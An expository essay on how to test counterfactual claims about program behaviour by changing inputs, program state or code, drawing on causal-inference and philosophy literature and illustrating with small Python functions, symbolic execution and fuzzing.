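# Checking counterfactual claims about code by intervening on inputs and program state

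## Counterfactual claims about code and why a trace cannot settle them

A counterfactual claim about code states what a program would have done if some condition had been different. Programmers make such claims when they explain code to one another ("if the file were missing, it would fall back to the defaults"), and language models generate them when asked what a function does. Because the claim is about a run that never happened, examining the actual run is usually not enough to check it, and someone has to change the condition and run the program again.

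Take a short Python function that computes the mean of a list of numbers:

```python
def average(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    total = 0
    for i in range(n):
        total += xs[i]
    if not xs:
        return 0
    return total / n
```

Here `range(n)` supplies the whole numbers from 0 up to n − 1, and the loop body, `total += xs[i]`, runs once for each of them. The condition `not xs` is true when the list is empty. (The check for an empty list comes after the loop, which is an odd place for it but does no harm in ordinary use.) Called on the list [4, 6, 8], the function goes through these steps:

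| Step | Statement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `n = len(xs)` | n becomes 3 |
| 2 | `total = 0` | total becomes 0 |
| 3 | `for i in range(n)` | i becomes 0 |
| 4 | `total += xs[i]` | total becomes 4 |
| 5 | `for i in range(n)` | i becomes 1 |
| 6 | `total += xs[i]` | total becomes 10 |
| 7 | `for i in range(n)` | i becomes 2 |
| 8 | `total += xs[i]` | total becomes 18 |
| 9 | `for i in range(n)` | no numbers left, the loop ends |
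| 10 | `if not xs` | false |
| 11 | `return total / n` | returns 6.0 |

A table like this is a trace, which is a record of the statements a run executed and, often, the values they produced. This trace cannot settle the claim "if n were zero the loop would be skipped", because it only records a run in which n is 3 throughout.

A second program differs from the first only in using `range(max(n, 1))` instead of `range(n)`. On [4, 6, 8], it runs the same eleven steps with the same values in the same order, because the larger of 3 and 1 is 3. When n is zero, however, the altered line supplies one number instead of none, so the program enters the loop. The claim is therefore true only of the first program. If the traces for [4, 6, 8] list line numbers rather than statements, they are identical and cannot be used to tell the programs apart.

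A reader who knows Python can see without a test that the claim is true of the original function, because `range(0)` is empty. That conclusion comes from the code and the rules of the language, not from the trace. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, calls this kind of reasoning deduction. It works well for eight lines, but it relies on an abstraction of the program, which may leave out the detail that matters. Size is also a problem. Zeller shows a single moment in a run of the GNU C compiler with 42,991 variables and 44,290 references between them.

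A trace alone also cannot explain why something did *not* happen, because it has no entry for an instruction that never ran. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (Ko and Myers, 2010) describes the Whyline, a debugger in which a developer clicks on some output and picks a question about it. To explain why an instruction did not run, the Whyline starts from that instruction and works backwards through the program's control-flow graph, a map of which instructions can follow which, until it reaches something the trace does contain, such as a condition that came out false. If the graph lacks a call because the analysis could not detect it, the Whyline may report that nothing calls a method when something does.

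A partial exception is a trace that happens to include a case that fits the claim. Suppose the traced program called `average` twice, on [4, 6, 8] and then on an empty list. In the second call, n is zero and the trace records no loop steps. But the list is also empty, so the trace can't show which of the two conditions caused the loop to be skipped. If the loop had been written as `for x in xs: total += x`, the second call would also have skipped it, regardless of n.

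### Terms

Program state means the values of all variables and memory, and the position in the code, at one moment of a run. After step 4 above, the state of `average` is xs = [4, 6, 8], n = 3, total = 4, i = 0, with the `for` line next. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) defines state slightly more narrowly, as a mapping from variables to values, and defines a trace as a sequence of pairs, each holding one executed statement and its corresponding state.

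A branch is a point at which the current state decides which statement comes next. The two branches in `average` are the `for` line, where the run either enters the loop body or leaves the loop, and the `if` line. Two paths through a program can share every step up to a branch and then diverge. Hasanov and colleagues use the term "counterfactual path" for the one the run did not take. In the running example, the paths diverge at step 3, where the run entered the loop body, whereas the counterfactual path, according to the claim, goes straight to `if not xs`.

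The antecedent is the "if" part of a counterfactual claim ("n were zero") and the consequent is the "would" part ("the loop would be skipped"). The original run is the one the claim is about, and the altered run is the one used to test it.

The two runs differ by an intervention, a deliberate change to one thing while the program determines the rest. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) defines this as forcing one or more variables to particular values without disturbing the mechanisms that control the others. Those mechanisms must be left alone because a tester who sets n to zero and then also steps past the loop by hand has assumed the result being tested. The antecedent still doesn't specify whether n is zero because the list is empty or because someone overwrote n mid-run. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) makes the same distinction in general terms, between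 changing the background conditions and changing the law that sets a variable.

### Four kinds of claim

Explanations of code mix several kinds of statement, often within one sentence, and they need different evidence.

"The loop ran three times" is a factual claim. It is about one run, and an accurate trace of that run settles it.

"If n were zero the loop would be skipped", said of the call on [4, 6, 8], is a counterfactual claim. It is also about one run, but it pairs that run with another in which n is zero. Formal specification has a related distinction. *Tracy, Traces, and Transducers* (2024) explains that most classical specification languages describe one trace at a time and so cannot express some properties, such as that equal inputs always lead to equal outputs. Violating this property takes two traces with the same input and different outputs. Clarkson and Schneider named such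 properties hyperproperties. Counterfactual claims are not quite the same, since the altered run alone shows whether the loop was skipped. The original run is needed to determine what the altered run must keep the same.

"Whenever n is zero the loop is skipped" is a general claim about every possible run of the program, so a single counterexample refutes it, but a single run that agrees with it doesn't prove it. People move from the counterfactual claim to the general one without noticing, because the two sound nearly alike in English. Often they need only the counterfactual claim. *Information Needs*, an article on programming tools, observes that developers' questions tend to be about what code does when specific events occur, rather than about all its executions.

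Finally, there are causal claims, such as "it failed because n was zero". `average` as written does not fail on an empty list, but if we delete the two lines that check for one, `average([])` divides zero by zero and Python stops with an error. The causal claim then says three things: n was zero, the call failed, and the call would not have failed had n been something else. The trace of the failed call confirms the first two. The third is counterfactual and comes from the standard definition of a cause, which Zeller gives as an event that precedes another and without which the other would not have occurred. He concludes that observing a run yields facts, but that only experiments, meaning new runs made for the purpose, can establish a cause. *Causal Testing* (2018) applies this idea to failing tests with a method that modifies a test, reruns it and derives claims about the root cause from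 what changes.

### Pearl's three levels and three steps

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. He holds that nobody can answer a question at one level using only information from a lower level, which explains why more traces would not help.

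The typical expression for association, or seeing, is P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x. For `average`, x might be "n is zero" and y might be "the loop is skipped", and the evidence might be a log of ten thousand ordinary calls. The loop was skipped in every call where n was zero, so the probability is 1. It would also be 1 for the version with `for x in xs`, where n has no influence on the loop.

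Intervention means setting a variable, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets x. Here the tester overwrites n with zero and runs the function. This distinguishes the two versions, because only the one that loops over xs directly keeps looping.

A counterfactual concerns something that has already happened. Pearl writes it as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred had x held, given that in fact x′ held and y′ occurred. In the example, x′ is "n was 3" and y′ is "the loop ran three times". Including x′ and y′ ties the question to one particular run and its peculiarities.

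Answering a question of this third kind takes three steps. Abduction infers the hidden conditions of the actual run from observations of that run. Intervention, which Pearl also calls "action", makes the change. Prediction works out what follows. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) relates these steps to the levels. The procedure answers questions of association if the intervention step is empty, and questions of intervention if only the abduction step is empty.

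For `average`, abduction is almost unnecessary because the result depends only on the list, which is known. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Counterfactuals* that in such cases the counterfactual question reduces to an interventional one, and they wrote small Python functions in which it does not. One of them draws a random whole number r from 2 to 8 and keeps it hidden. If x is above 15, the function returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

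Suppose a call with x at 20 returned 23, and we want to know what it would have returned had x been 10. The first step, abduction, is to infer r from the observed result. The product r × x would have been at least 100, so the function must have added, and r was 3. With r kept at 3 and x set to 10, the prediction is 3 − 10 = −7. Rerunning the function with x at 10 without this step draws a new r and gives a result anywhere from −8 to −2, which is right one time in seven. Abduction doesn't always identify a single value. Vashishtha and colleagues designed the arithmetic in their training problems so that several values of r could fit the same observation, and the correct answer is then the whole set of outcomes that remain possible.

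In real programs, r can be the clock, random numbers, the order in which threads run, or replies from a network. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, uses a game to show that we have to know whether the die would have shown the same number before we can say what would have happened after a different move.

Pearl treats this as a hard barrier in most sciences, since nobody can take patients who received a drug and run the same experiment on them without it. Zeller notes that programmers can repeat a run as often as they like and change its circumstances at will, and he calls debugging the only science that can claim to deal with actual causality. This claim depends on the hidden conditions staying the same between runs. If the program reads a clock or draws random numbers, someone must either infer those values or have logged them during the original run, as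 record-and-replay debuggers do. Zeller holds that causality cannot be proved without determinism. That seems too strict, because many repeated runs can still show that a change makes a failure rarer. However, that evidence is at Pearl's second level and doesn't establish what would have happened in the one run someone is asking about.

### Who needs such checks

People need counterfactual claims about code most often when debugging. *Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning* (2026) describes a line of research that treats debugging as asking questions about a program's behaviour and gathering evidence to answer them. Ko and Myers found that "why not" questions are often the majority of what developers ask, and a useful answer to one is usually counterfactual, such as "the button would have turned red if this field had been true". They also report that developers' first guesses about the code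 behind a problem were wrong almost 90% of the time. Guessing where a bug lies is harder than guessing what one loop does, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it suggests that reading and intuition are unreliable ways to check counterfactual claims.

For *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code* (2010), LaToza and Myers asked 179 professional developers at Microsoft which hard questions about code they had recently faced. The 94 distinct questions they collected included "Why didn't this happen?", "What does this do in this case?" and "What parameter values could lead to this case?" Only three reports mentioned the first. This low count need not conflict with Ko and Myers, because the survey collected questions that developers remembered as hard and did not measure how often they came up.

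A second, newer group judges or trains code assistants on their explanations. *LongRM* (2025), a paper on models that score other models' answers, includes a rubric that rates an explanation of code from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness, clarity and faithfulness. The judge receives the source code and the explanation, and has to score the explanation by reading them. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) uses a language model to turn real traces into prose for training. The model is instructed to keep strictly to the trace and to end with the function's output in a form that a program can check. This grounds claims about what happened in the recorded run well, but the trace doesn't show what would have happened on other inputs.

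Such sentences seem to be harder for models. When Vashishtha and colleagues hid r, accuracy fell by 25 to 40% for strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced both, but the difficulty was mostly in the abduction step, and larger models were not reliably better at that step than smaller ones.

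## Turning a claim into a test

The sentence "if n were zero the loop would be skipped" leaves out most of what a tester needs to know before running anything. Six details make it runnable. Here is one way to supply them for the call on [4, 6, 8]:

| Field | What to write down | For this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Thing changed | The input, variable, branch or line that the tester alters | n |
| New value | What it becomes | 0 |
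| Moment | When the change happens | Just after `n = len(xs)` |
| Held fixed | What the altered run must share with the original run | The code, and xs = [4, 6, 8] |
| Observable | The output, error or executed line that decides the consequent | Whether `total += xs[i]` runs |
| Scope | This run, or all runs | This run |

Timing matters more than the English sentence suggests, because setting n to zero tests the claim only if it happens after the first line runs and before the loop starts. If the tester sets n to zero before the first line, that line replaces it with 3 and the run is unchanged. If the tester waits until the loop has started, Python has already worked out `range(n)`, so the body still runs three times and the function then fails when it divides 18 by zero.

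The entry should also state whether the new value is held fixed or can be changed by later code. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines an intervention as a change to a program's code that sets a variable at the start and blocks every later change to it. The distinction makes no difference for n, which the function assigns only once, but it does for the claim "if total were zero, the function would return 0". Holding total at zero throughout gives 0 / 3, so the claim is true. If total is instead set to zero once, after the second pass through the loop, the third pass adds 8 and the function returns about 2.67, so the claim is false.

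Icard also shows why a tester should change only what the antecedent mentions. In his example, two neighbours, Bea and Cam, would each help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already on the way. Each checks once before setting out. In a small program that simulates this, setting "Alf is in trouble" to true sends both of them. If the tester also holds "Bea goes to help" at true from the start, Cam sees her going and stays at home, even though Bea would have gone anyway.

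Some antecedents don't specify a single new value. "If n were smaller, the result would be smaller" could mean n = 2, n = 1 or n = 0. When the tester overwrites n, these give 5.0, 4.0 and an error, respectively. Antecedents joined by "or" cause a similar problem in formal work. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes an extension of causal models in which "if A or B, then C" is true only if C follows from A, from B and from both together. Halpern and Pass see no clear reason to accept that rule. A tester can avoid the problem by listing the values and running a separate test for each.

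It helps to choose an observable that a machine can check. Hasanov and colleagues reduce each run to the set of line numbers it executed and accept an altered input only if the target branch appears in that set. For the loop claim, the line to look for is in the loop body, because the `for` line runs even when the body doesn't.

"Held fixed" covers the code, the other inputs and any randomness. The functions that Vashishtha and colleagues generated for training take a random seed as an argument, so calling one again with a new x and the same seed leaves the hidden number r unchanged.

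### Two ways for n to be zero

The table above treats "n were zero" as a state change, in which the tester overwrites n while xs stays [4, 6, 8]. But the function computes n from xs, and many people who hear the sentence will think of an empty list, which is an input change. To test that reading, the tester changes xs to [] before the call.

Under either reading, "the loop would be skipped" is true, because both lead to `range(0)`, which is empty.

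The claim "if n were zero, the function would return 0" holds when the input is an empty list but fails when n is overwritten with zero. In both cases, the run skips the loop and reaches `if not xs`. With an empty list, the condition is true, so the function returns 0. With n overwritten, the list still has three numbers in it, so the condition is false and the run goes on to `return total / n`, where it divides zero by zero and stops with an error.

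The readings give different answers here because xs affects the return value both through n and directly through the `if` line. An empty list changes both n and the result of the `if` line, whereas overwriting n changes only n. Whether the loop runs depends on xs only through n, so for that consequent it doesn't matter how n became zero.

De Aguas and Jullum (2026) prove in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* that, roughly, a tester can replace a change in background conditions with an intervention on a later variable if every relevant effect of the change passes through that variable. They also require a second condition about hidden background information, but this condition should not matter for a deterministic function whose inputs are all known. Before running anything, a tester can therefore trace the paths by which the input can reach the observable. If one of them bypasses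 the variable in the antecedent, the two readings may disagree.

### Nearest worlds and interventions

Philosophers met this ambiguity long before anyone tested claims about code. The best-known account of counterfactuals comes from David Lewis, who evaluated them by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been. According to Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C. (It is also true, trivially, when A is impossible.)

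Whether the claim is true then depends on what counts as similar, and Lewis accepts that this varies with context. His example is Caesar in command during the Korean War. One can correctly say that he would have used the atom bomb, if we keep the weapons of the 1950s, or catapults, if we keep Caesar's knowledge, but not both together.

Lewis holds that we ordinarily imagine history running exactly as it did until shortly before the antecedent. A small local violation of the laws of nature (a "miracle") then brings the antecedent about, and the laws hold again afterwards. This is close to what a tester does by overwriting n. The run is identical up to that point, one value changes for no reason within the program, and the code determines the rest.

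Kit Fine objected that Lewis's account gives the wrong answer for "if Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust", because a world in which the signal fizzles out on its way to the rockets looks much more like ours than one in ruins. Lewis replied by ranking the criteria for similarity. The most important is avoiding large, widespread miracles, followed by keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same, and then avoiding even small miracles. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The world in which the signal fizzles out is therefore less similar to ours than the one in ruins, because it needs a second miracle and gains only approximate resemblance.

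A tester can make the same mistake that Lewis's ranking rules out. Suppose the tester sets n to zero, which skips the loop, and then restores n to 3 before the division to prevent a crash. The function returns 0 / 3, which is 0.0, so the claim that it would return 0 appears to pass. The altered run resembles the original more closely than a crash would, but only because the tester made a second intervention that is not part of the antecedent.

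Pearl reaches nearly the same practice without comparing worlds. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes a system as a set of equations, each of which assigns a value to one variable. He treats "had X been x" as an instruction to replace the equation for X with the constant x and leave all the others alone. Formally, the value Y would have had in background conditions u is

Yₓ(u) = Y_Mₓ(u),

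where M is the original set of equations and Mₓ is the set after the replacement. For `average`, u is the list [4, 6, 8], and the replacement turns `n = len(xs)` into `n = 0`. This cuts n off from its usual cause, so nothing about the list follows from n being zero.

Pearl's version seems more useful for testing code because it doesn't require a judgment of overall similarity, and a program's equations can be read in its source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers developed similarity accounts mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and that attempts to use them to decide particular cases have drawn intense criticism. However, programs have a built-in order that Pearl's equations lack, so a test needs the "moment" field.

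### Backtracking

Lewis also describes the other way of reasoning, backtracking, which runs from the antecedent back to what must have led to it. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. Backtracking leads to the opposite conclusion. Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. "If n were zero, the list would have to be empty, so the function would return 0" has the same form.

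Lewis thought such readings were legitimate in special contexts but set them aside, partly for a practical reason. In a deterministic world, avoiding every miracle means changing the entire past, and we know far too little to work out what would follow. This problem is much smaller for a simple program like `average`, because its past begins with the call and its behavior on an empty list is easy to see. In larger programs, the list may come from a file and the file from a user, so the tester has to decide how far back to go.

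Other philosophers have disputed Lewis's preference for a fixed past. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, offers an analysis that allows conditionals about both earlier and later times "in the same breath". One such conditional is "If n were zero, the list would be empty and the loop would be skipped". It is true for an input change, but its first half is false for a state change. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that in many ordinary cases Lewis's analysis doesn't deliver the fixed past it was meant to explain. His argument concerns irreversible physical processes. A tester who overwrites a variable partway through a run can ignore it because the earlier steps have already happened.

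In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers gave what they believe is the first general formal account of this kind of reasoning. They change only the background conditions, and by as little as possible. Their main example has three equations, which translate directly into code:

```python
def f(a, b, c):
    x = a
    y = x + b
    z = x + y + c
    return z
```

The call f(1, 1, −1) sets x to 1 and y to 2, and returns 2. To find what it would have returned if y had been 3, we can overwrite y or change the inputs. Overwriting y leaves x at 1 and gives 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Changing the inputs requires a and b to add up to 3, and many pairs do. Keeping a at 1 and raising b to 2 also gives 3. Raising a to 2 and keeping b at 1 gives 4, because raising a also raises x. Setting both to 1.5 gives 3.5.

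So the input reading has no single answer until someone decides which inputs may move. The three authors handle this with a probability distribution over altered backgrounds, given the original one, which usually favours small changes. In their example they use bell curves centred on the original values, with variance σₐ² for a and σ_b² for b. If r is the ratio σₐ²/σ_b², and c is still most likely to be −1, the expected result is

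3 + r / (1 + r).

This is close to 3 when a hardly moves, close to 4 when b hardly moves, and 3.5 when both move equally easily.

Few testers will want to specify a distribution. De Aguas and Jullum use a simpler method. They list the background conditions that may vary and pin the rest to their original values. They call the list a "scope", but in the fields above it belongs under "held fixed". If only b may vary, the answer is 3. If only c may vary, no call makes y equal to 3, so the claim has no answer under that restriction. They prove that, under mild assumptions, lengthening the list never rules out an antecedent that was already possible. A tester can therefore start by varying only the input most likely to be meant and add others if that fails.

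No combination of permitted inputs can make some antecedents true. For example, if n is the length of a list, no input satisfies "if n were −1", because a length can't be negative. Testing this claim requires changing the program's state directly, to one that no permitted input can produce.

### Choosing a reading

There are good arguments for each reading. Changing the state isolates the effect of n itself, and it can always make the antecedent true. Changing the input alone can't isolate that effect. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* illustrates this using systems that behave the same on every input but have different causal structures. For example, one program might run `x = u` and then `y = x`, while another runs `y = u` and then `x = y`. In both, an input that makes x equal to 5 also makes y equal to 5, but overwriting x changes y only in the first program.

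Changing an input has the advantage that the program really can produce the result. The division by zero in `average` is an accurate result of the state change, but no caller could cause it, because a list with three elements never has length zero. Warning users of the function about it would be misleading.

Recent papers largely agree on when each reading fits. *Transporting the Past* (2026) assigns interventions to questions about what a hypothetical manipulation would cause. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) favours backtracking for questions about how individuals respond to changed circumstances. De Aguas and Jullum match interventions to questions about what to do and backtracking to diagnosis, which asks what would have had to differ for another outcome to occur.

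A workable rule for code is to ask whether the speaker treats the variable as computed or as given. If the speaker imagines the program setting n to zero as it normally would, n is treated as computed, and the tester should change the input. Examples include "if n were zero, as it is for an empty list" and "if a user had no orders, n would be zero". If the speaker takes the value for granted, whatever produced it, the tester should overwrite n. Examples include "suppose something had set n to zero by this point" and most remarks about what a particular line does with n. If the antecedent names an input directly, as in "if xs were empty", the tester should change that input.

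Lewis points out that the phrase "would have to" tends to mark backtracking. In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013) varied the order in which they asked people about a counterfactual state. People backtracked more often when explicitly asked to consider its causes, and most did not when asked directly about its effects. In *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, Navarre, Quillien and colleagues compared versions of a computational model on existing data of this kind. The version that best matched people's judgments both backtracks and is sensitive to order. The same sentence can therefore mean different things depending on what came just before it, so a tester who sees it without that context may have to guess which meaning was intended.

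When guessing which reading a claim intends, I would not favour one because it makes the claim true, since a test conducted this way will hardly ever refute anything. Doing so is reasonable in conversation, where Lewis observes that listeners tend to favour an interpretation that gives a sentence a chance of being true. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* likewise cites a suggestion that people prefer to backtrack exactly when doing so makes the claim true. The tester should write down the reading before running the program. If the wording is ambiguous, it is better to test both readings and report both results. For "the function would return 0", the report would be "true for an empty list, false if n alone changes".

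### Changes to the code

A third kind of antecedent changes the program itself, as in "if the guard were removed, the function would crash". The guard is the two lines that check for an empty list and return 0. Without them, `average([4, 6, 8])` still returns 6.0, so the claim is false for the original run. It is true for a call on an empty list, which is presumably what the speaker meant. Claims about edits often leave the input unstated, so the tester has to fill it in under "held fixed".

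The test needs to specify the exact edit, because "removing the guard" is ambiguous. It could also mean deleting the `if` line but keeping `return 0` as an ordinary statement, which makes the function return 0 for every list. The safest entry under "new value" is the full text of the edited function.

In formal work, there is little difference between editing code and changing state. Icard's interventions turn one program into another, and *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (Witty, Lew and colleagues, 2019) represents interventions as programs that edit source code. *Causal, Casual and Curious* describes Pearl's version as "mini-surgery" that removes the equation for one variable. In practice, the two differ in how often the change applies. Deleting `total += xs[i]` and leaving an empty loop body affects all three passes, so the function returns 0.0. Skipping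 that line only on the second pass leaves out the 6, so the function returns 4.0.

### Claims that no run can test

Some sentences sound like counterfactual claims about code but can't be tested by running it. For example, "If the list were empty, the function ought to raise an error" is normative. Running `average([])` shows that it returns 0, but whether it should depends on what callers need. A run can still check a factual claim made in support of the normative one. If someone argues that callers would mistake an empty list for a list of zeros, the tester can compare `average([])` with `average([0, 0])`. Python treats the results, 0 and 0.0, as equal, so that part of the argument is correct.

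Claims about intent also have a part that can be tested. The claim "The author added the guard so that empty lists wouldn't crash the function" is about a person's purpose, and the evidence for it would be a commit message, a comment or the author's own word. Running the function on an empty list without the guard can show that it crashes. That makes the claim about purpose plausible, but the author may have copied the lines from elsewhere without thinking about them.

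Vague claims benefit most from rewriting. In "if the list were long, the function would be slow", "long" needs a number, and "slow" needs a measurement and a limit. One version would be "if xs held ten million numbers, `average(xs)` would take more than a second on this machine". The tester then records the Python version under "held fixed" and the running time under "observable". Both figures in the claim are debatable, so it is best to agree on them with the speaker before the run.

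Sometimes one vague word covers several tests with different results. "If the list were empty, the function would handle it gracefully" could mean any of these:

| Rewritten claim about `average([])` | Result |
|---|---|
| It would finish without an error | True |
| It would return a number | True |
| It would return something a caller could distinguish from a real mean using `==` | False |

The claim is true if the speaker meant only that the program keeps running, but false if they meant that callers can rely on the answer. If the tester can't ask the speaker, they should report all three results instead of a single verdict on "gracefully".

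## Running the program again with a different input

The simplest way to test a counterfactual claim is to call the program with another input. This needs no debugger and leaves the code as it is. Take the claim "if n were 4, the average would be higher", said of the call `average([4, 6, 8])`, which returned 6.0. The tester works through these steps:

1. Run the original input again and confirm that it still returns 6.0.
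2. Choose an input that should make n equal to 4, such as [4, 6, 8, 10].
3. Run it with the same code, Python version, files, settings and random seed.
4. Confirm that n really was 4 just after `n = len(xs)`.
5. Compare the result with 6.0.

The altered run returns 28 / 4, which is 7.0, so the claim holds for this input.

The first step is a control. If the original input returns 6.0 once and 5.8 the next time, something besides the input affects the result, and a different result in step 5 may have nothing to do with n. Earlier calls can also affect the result, so it is best to start a new process for each run. CrossHair is a tool that looks for inputs on which a Python function misbehaves, and its developers warn that cached results and changes to global variables can make a function behave differently on the same arguments.

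For step 4, the tester can print n at the stated line or stop the program there with a breakpoint. If the line runs more than once, the tester also has to specify which execution to check. In the original run, for example, total is 10 when the loop adds its third number, but not when it adds the first two.

### The empty test

Step 4 is easy to skip, and skipping it can make a claim seem to pass when nobody has tested it. Suppose a colleague has changed `average` so that it ignores missing values:

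```python
def average(xs):
    xs = [x for x in xs if x is not None]
    n = len(xs)
    ...
```

Someone claims that if n were 4, the result would still be 6.0. The tester passes in the four-item list [4, 6, 8, None] and gets 6.0. But the new line of code removed the fourth item, so n was 3 and the run didn't test the claim. With [4, 6, 8, 10], n is 4 and the result is 7.0.

Automated checks can easily pass without testing the claim, because a statement of the form "if A, then C" counts as true of any run in which A is false. A check written as `if n == 4: assert result == 6.0` passes on every list that doesn't have four numbers. Writing `assert n == 4` as a separate check, before looking at the result, makes the test fail visibly on those lists. The tester then marks the claim "unresolved" and looks for another input.

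*Error Explanation with Distance Metrics*, by Groce, Chaki and colleagues, describes a tool called explain, which takes a failing run of a C program and searches for the most similar run that doesn't fail. They tried it on part of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on US commercial aircraft, using versions with known faults. In one version, the failing check had the form "if P, then not Q". The tool first lowered an input from 400 to 159, which made P false. The check then passed, but the change didn't explain why Q had been true. They added the assumption that P must hold and started from a new failing run. This time the tool found a run in which the same input went from 500 to 504, and the differences led to the faulty line, where someone had replaced `>=` with `>`. Four of the five versions they examined this way needed such an assumption.

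Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test inputs, lets the tester state a claim's antecedent with `assume()`. The library discards any input that doesn't satisfy the antecedent and tries another. The *Health checks* page of its documentation also lists a warning for tests that discard too many inputs.

### Finding an input that produces the condition

Any list of four numbers makes n equal to 4. Finding an input is harder when the program computes the variable from several others, as in this function for pricing a delivery:

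```python
def quote(weight, distance):
    cost = 2 * weight + distance
    vehicle = "bike"
    if weight > 10:
        cost += 5
        vehicle = "van"
    return vehicle, cost
```

The call `quote(8, 10)` returns "bike" and 26. Someone says of it, "if the cost were 40, the parcel would still go by bike". To test this with an input change, we need a weight and a distance, both whole numbers of zero or more, for which cost is 40 at the `return` line. The program turns inputs into a cost, and the tester has to go the other way. (Hasanov and colleagues set language models a similar task in their benchmark DexBench.)

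Most tools search for an input that reaches a line or breaks an assertion, not for one that gives a variable a certain value. To find an input that satisfies the antecedent, the tester can insert its opposite, `assert cost != 40`, before the `return` line in a copy of the function. Any input that breaks the assertion satisfies the antecedent, and the tester then runs that input on the unmodified function. The package hypothesis-crosshair, which connects Hypothesis to CrossHair, uses a test of this kind as its example, `assert x != 123456789`.

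The least technical way to search is to make small edits to the original input. With the weight at 8 and the distance at 10, the cost is 14 short of 40. Adding 1 to the distance adds 1 to the cost, so a distance of 24 brings the cost to 40. A program can search the same way by measuring the gap between each attempt and the target, here |cost − 40|, and keeping the edits that reduce it.

*Causal Testing* describes Holmes, a prototype that automates small edits to inputs. Holmes generates many variants of a failing test's input and runs them all, looking for similar inputs that pass. For text, it rejects variants more than three single-character edits away from the original. In one of the paper's examples, the code accepted one of the hexadecimal numbers 0xfade and 0Xfade but failed on the other, although both are valid and differ only in the case of one letter. A tester checking a counterfactual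 claim makes the same kind of edits, but to find an input that satisfies the claim's antecedent rather than one that changes the outcome. Delta debugging uses related edits to shrink the difference between a passing run and a failing one.

Fuzzing tries far more inputs but chooses each one less carefully. The simplest fuzzers generate random inputs and run the code on them. *EmbedFuzz* (2024) describes the more effective coverage-guided version, in which extra instructions in the program signal when a run reaches new code. The fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new code and mutates them further, which gradually takes it deeper into the program. It doesn't analyze what the code means. As *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) explains, fuzzers of this kind use approximate information so that they can run faster.

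Trying random inputs works well for an antecedent such as "if the parcel went by van", which half of all random weights from 0 to about 20 would satisfy, but it works badly for exact values. A random 32-bit integer has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being 123456789, and coverage does not show that 123456788 was close.

### Solving for the input

Symbolic execution finds exact values by treating the inputs as unknowns in an equation. As the tool goes through the code, it records each variable's value as a formula over the inputs. It also records the path condition, which is what must be true of the inputs for the run to have taken each branch it took. *Killing Stubborn Mutants with Symbolic Execution* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition under which an input follows a path exactly when it satisfies that path's condition.

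For `quote`, call the unknown weight w and the unknown distance d. The first line makes cost equal to 2w + d. At the `if` line, the analysis splits in two. On one path, the program skips the indented lines, so the path condition is

w ≤ 10,

and cost is still 2w + d when the run reaches `return`. Adding the antecedent gives

w ≤ 10 and 2w + d = 40.

Setting w to 8 gives d = 24. On the other path, w is greater than 10 and the program adds 5 to the cost, so the requirement is

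w > 10 and 2w + d + 5 = 40.

Setting w to 12 gives d = 11. Running the function confirms both solutions. `quote(8, 24)` returns "bike" and 40, and `quote(12, 11)` returns "van" and 40.

In practice, a program called a solver, such as the widely used Z3, finds the values. CrossHair's *How Does It Work?* explains how to do this in Python without analysing the source code. CrossHair calls the function with objects that behave like integers but hold formulas. Whenever Python reaches an `if`, CrossHair uses Z3 to check whether the condition could be true and whether it could be false. If both are possible, it picks one at random and adds that choice to the path condition. When an assertion fails, Z3 supplies actual numbers that would make it fail.

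Another version starts from a real run, which suits counterfactual claims because there always is one. Ball and Daniel (2016), in *Deconstructing Dynamic Symbolic Execution*, demonstrate it on a function that finds the largest of four numbers, a, b, c and d. With all four at zero, the run makes three comparisons, a < b, c < d and a < c, and all are false. They keep the comparisons before a chosen point as they were, reverse the one at that point, and solve for a new input. To reverse only the third, for example, the solver needs

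not (a < b) and not (c < d) and a < c,

and c = 2 with the others still at zero is a solution. Ball and Daniel deliberately choose solutions that keep as many inputs as possible at their original values. Each of their three new inputs changes a single number.

Starting from a real run also helps with code that a solver can't analyse. Ball and Daniel give the example of a branch that requires `unknown(x) == y`, where nothing is known about how `unknown` works. If they run it on 5013 and it returns 42, they can satisfy the condition by keeping x at 5013 and setting y to 42, without working out how to get x from y.

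An input from a solver still needs the check in step 4, because it can fail to change the branch taken, just as a guessed input can. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes a function that calls outside code to replace x with its absolute value and then reports an error if x is negative. The tool doesn't track the replacement, so it suggests x = −1. The outside code changes that to 1, and the run takes the same branch as before. The survey also cites a report in which more than 60% of generated inputs did not follow their predicted path.

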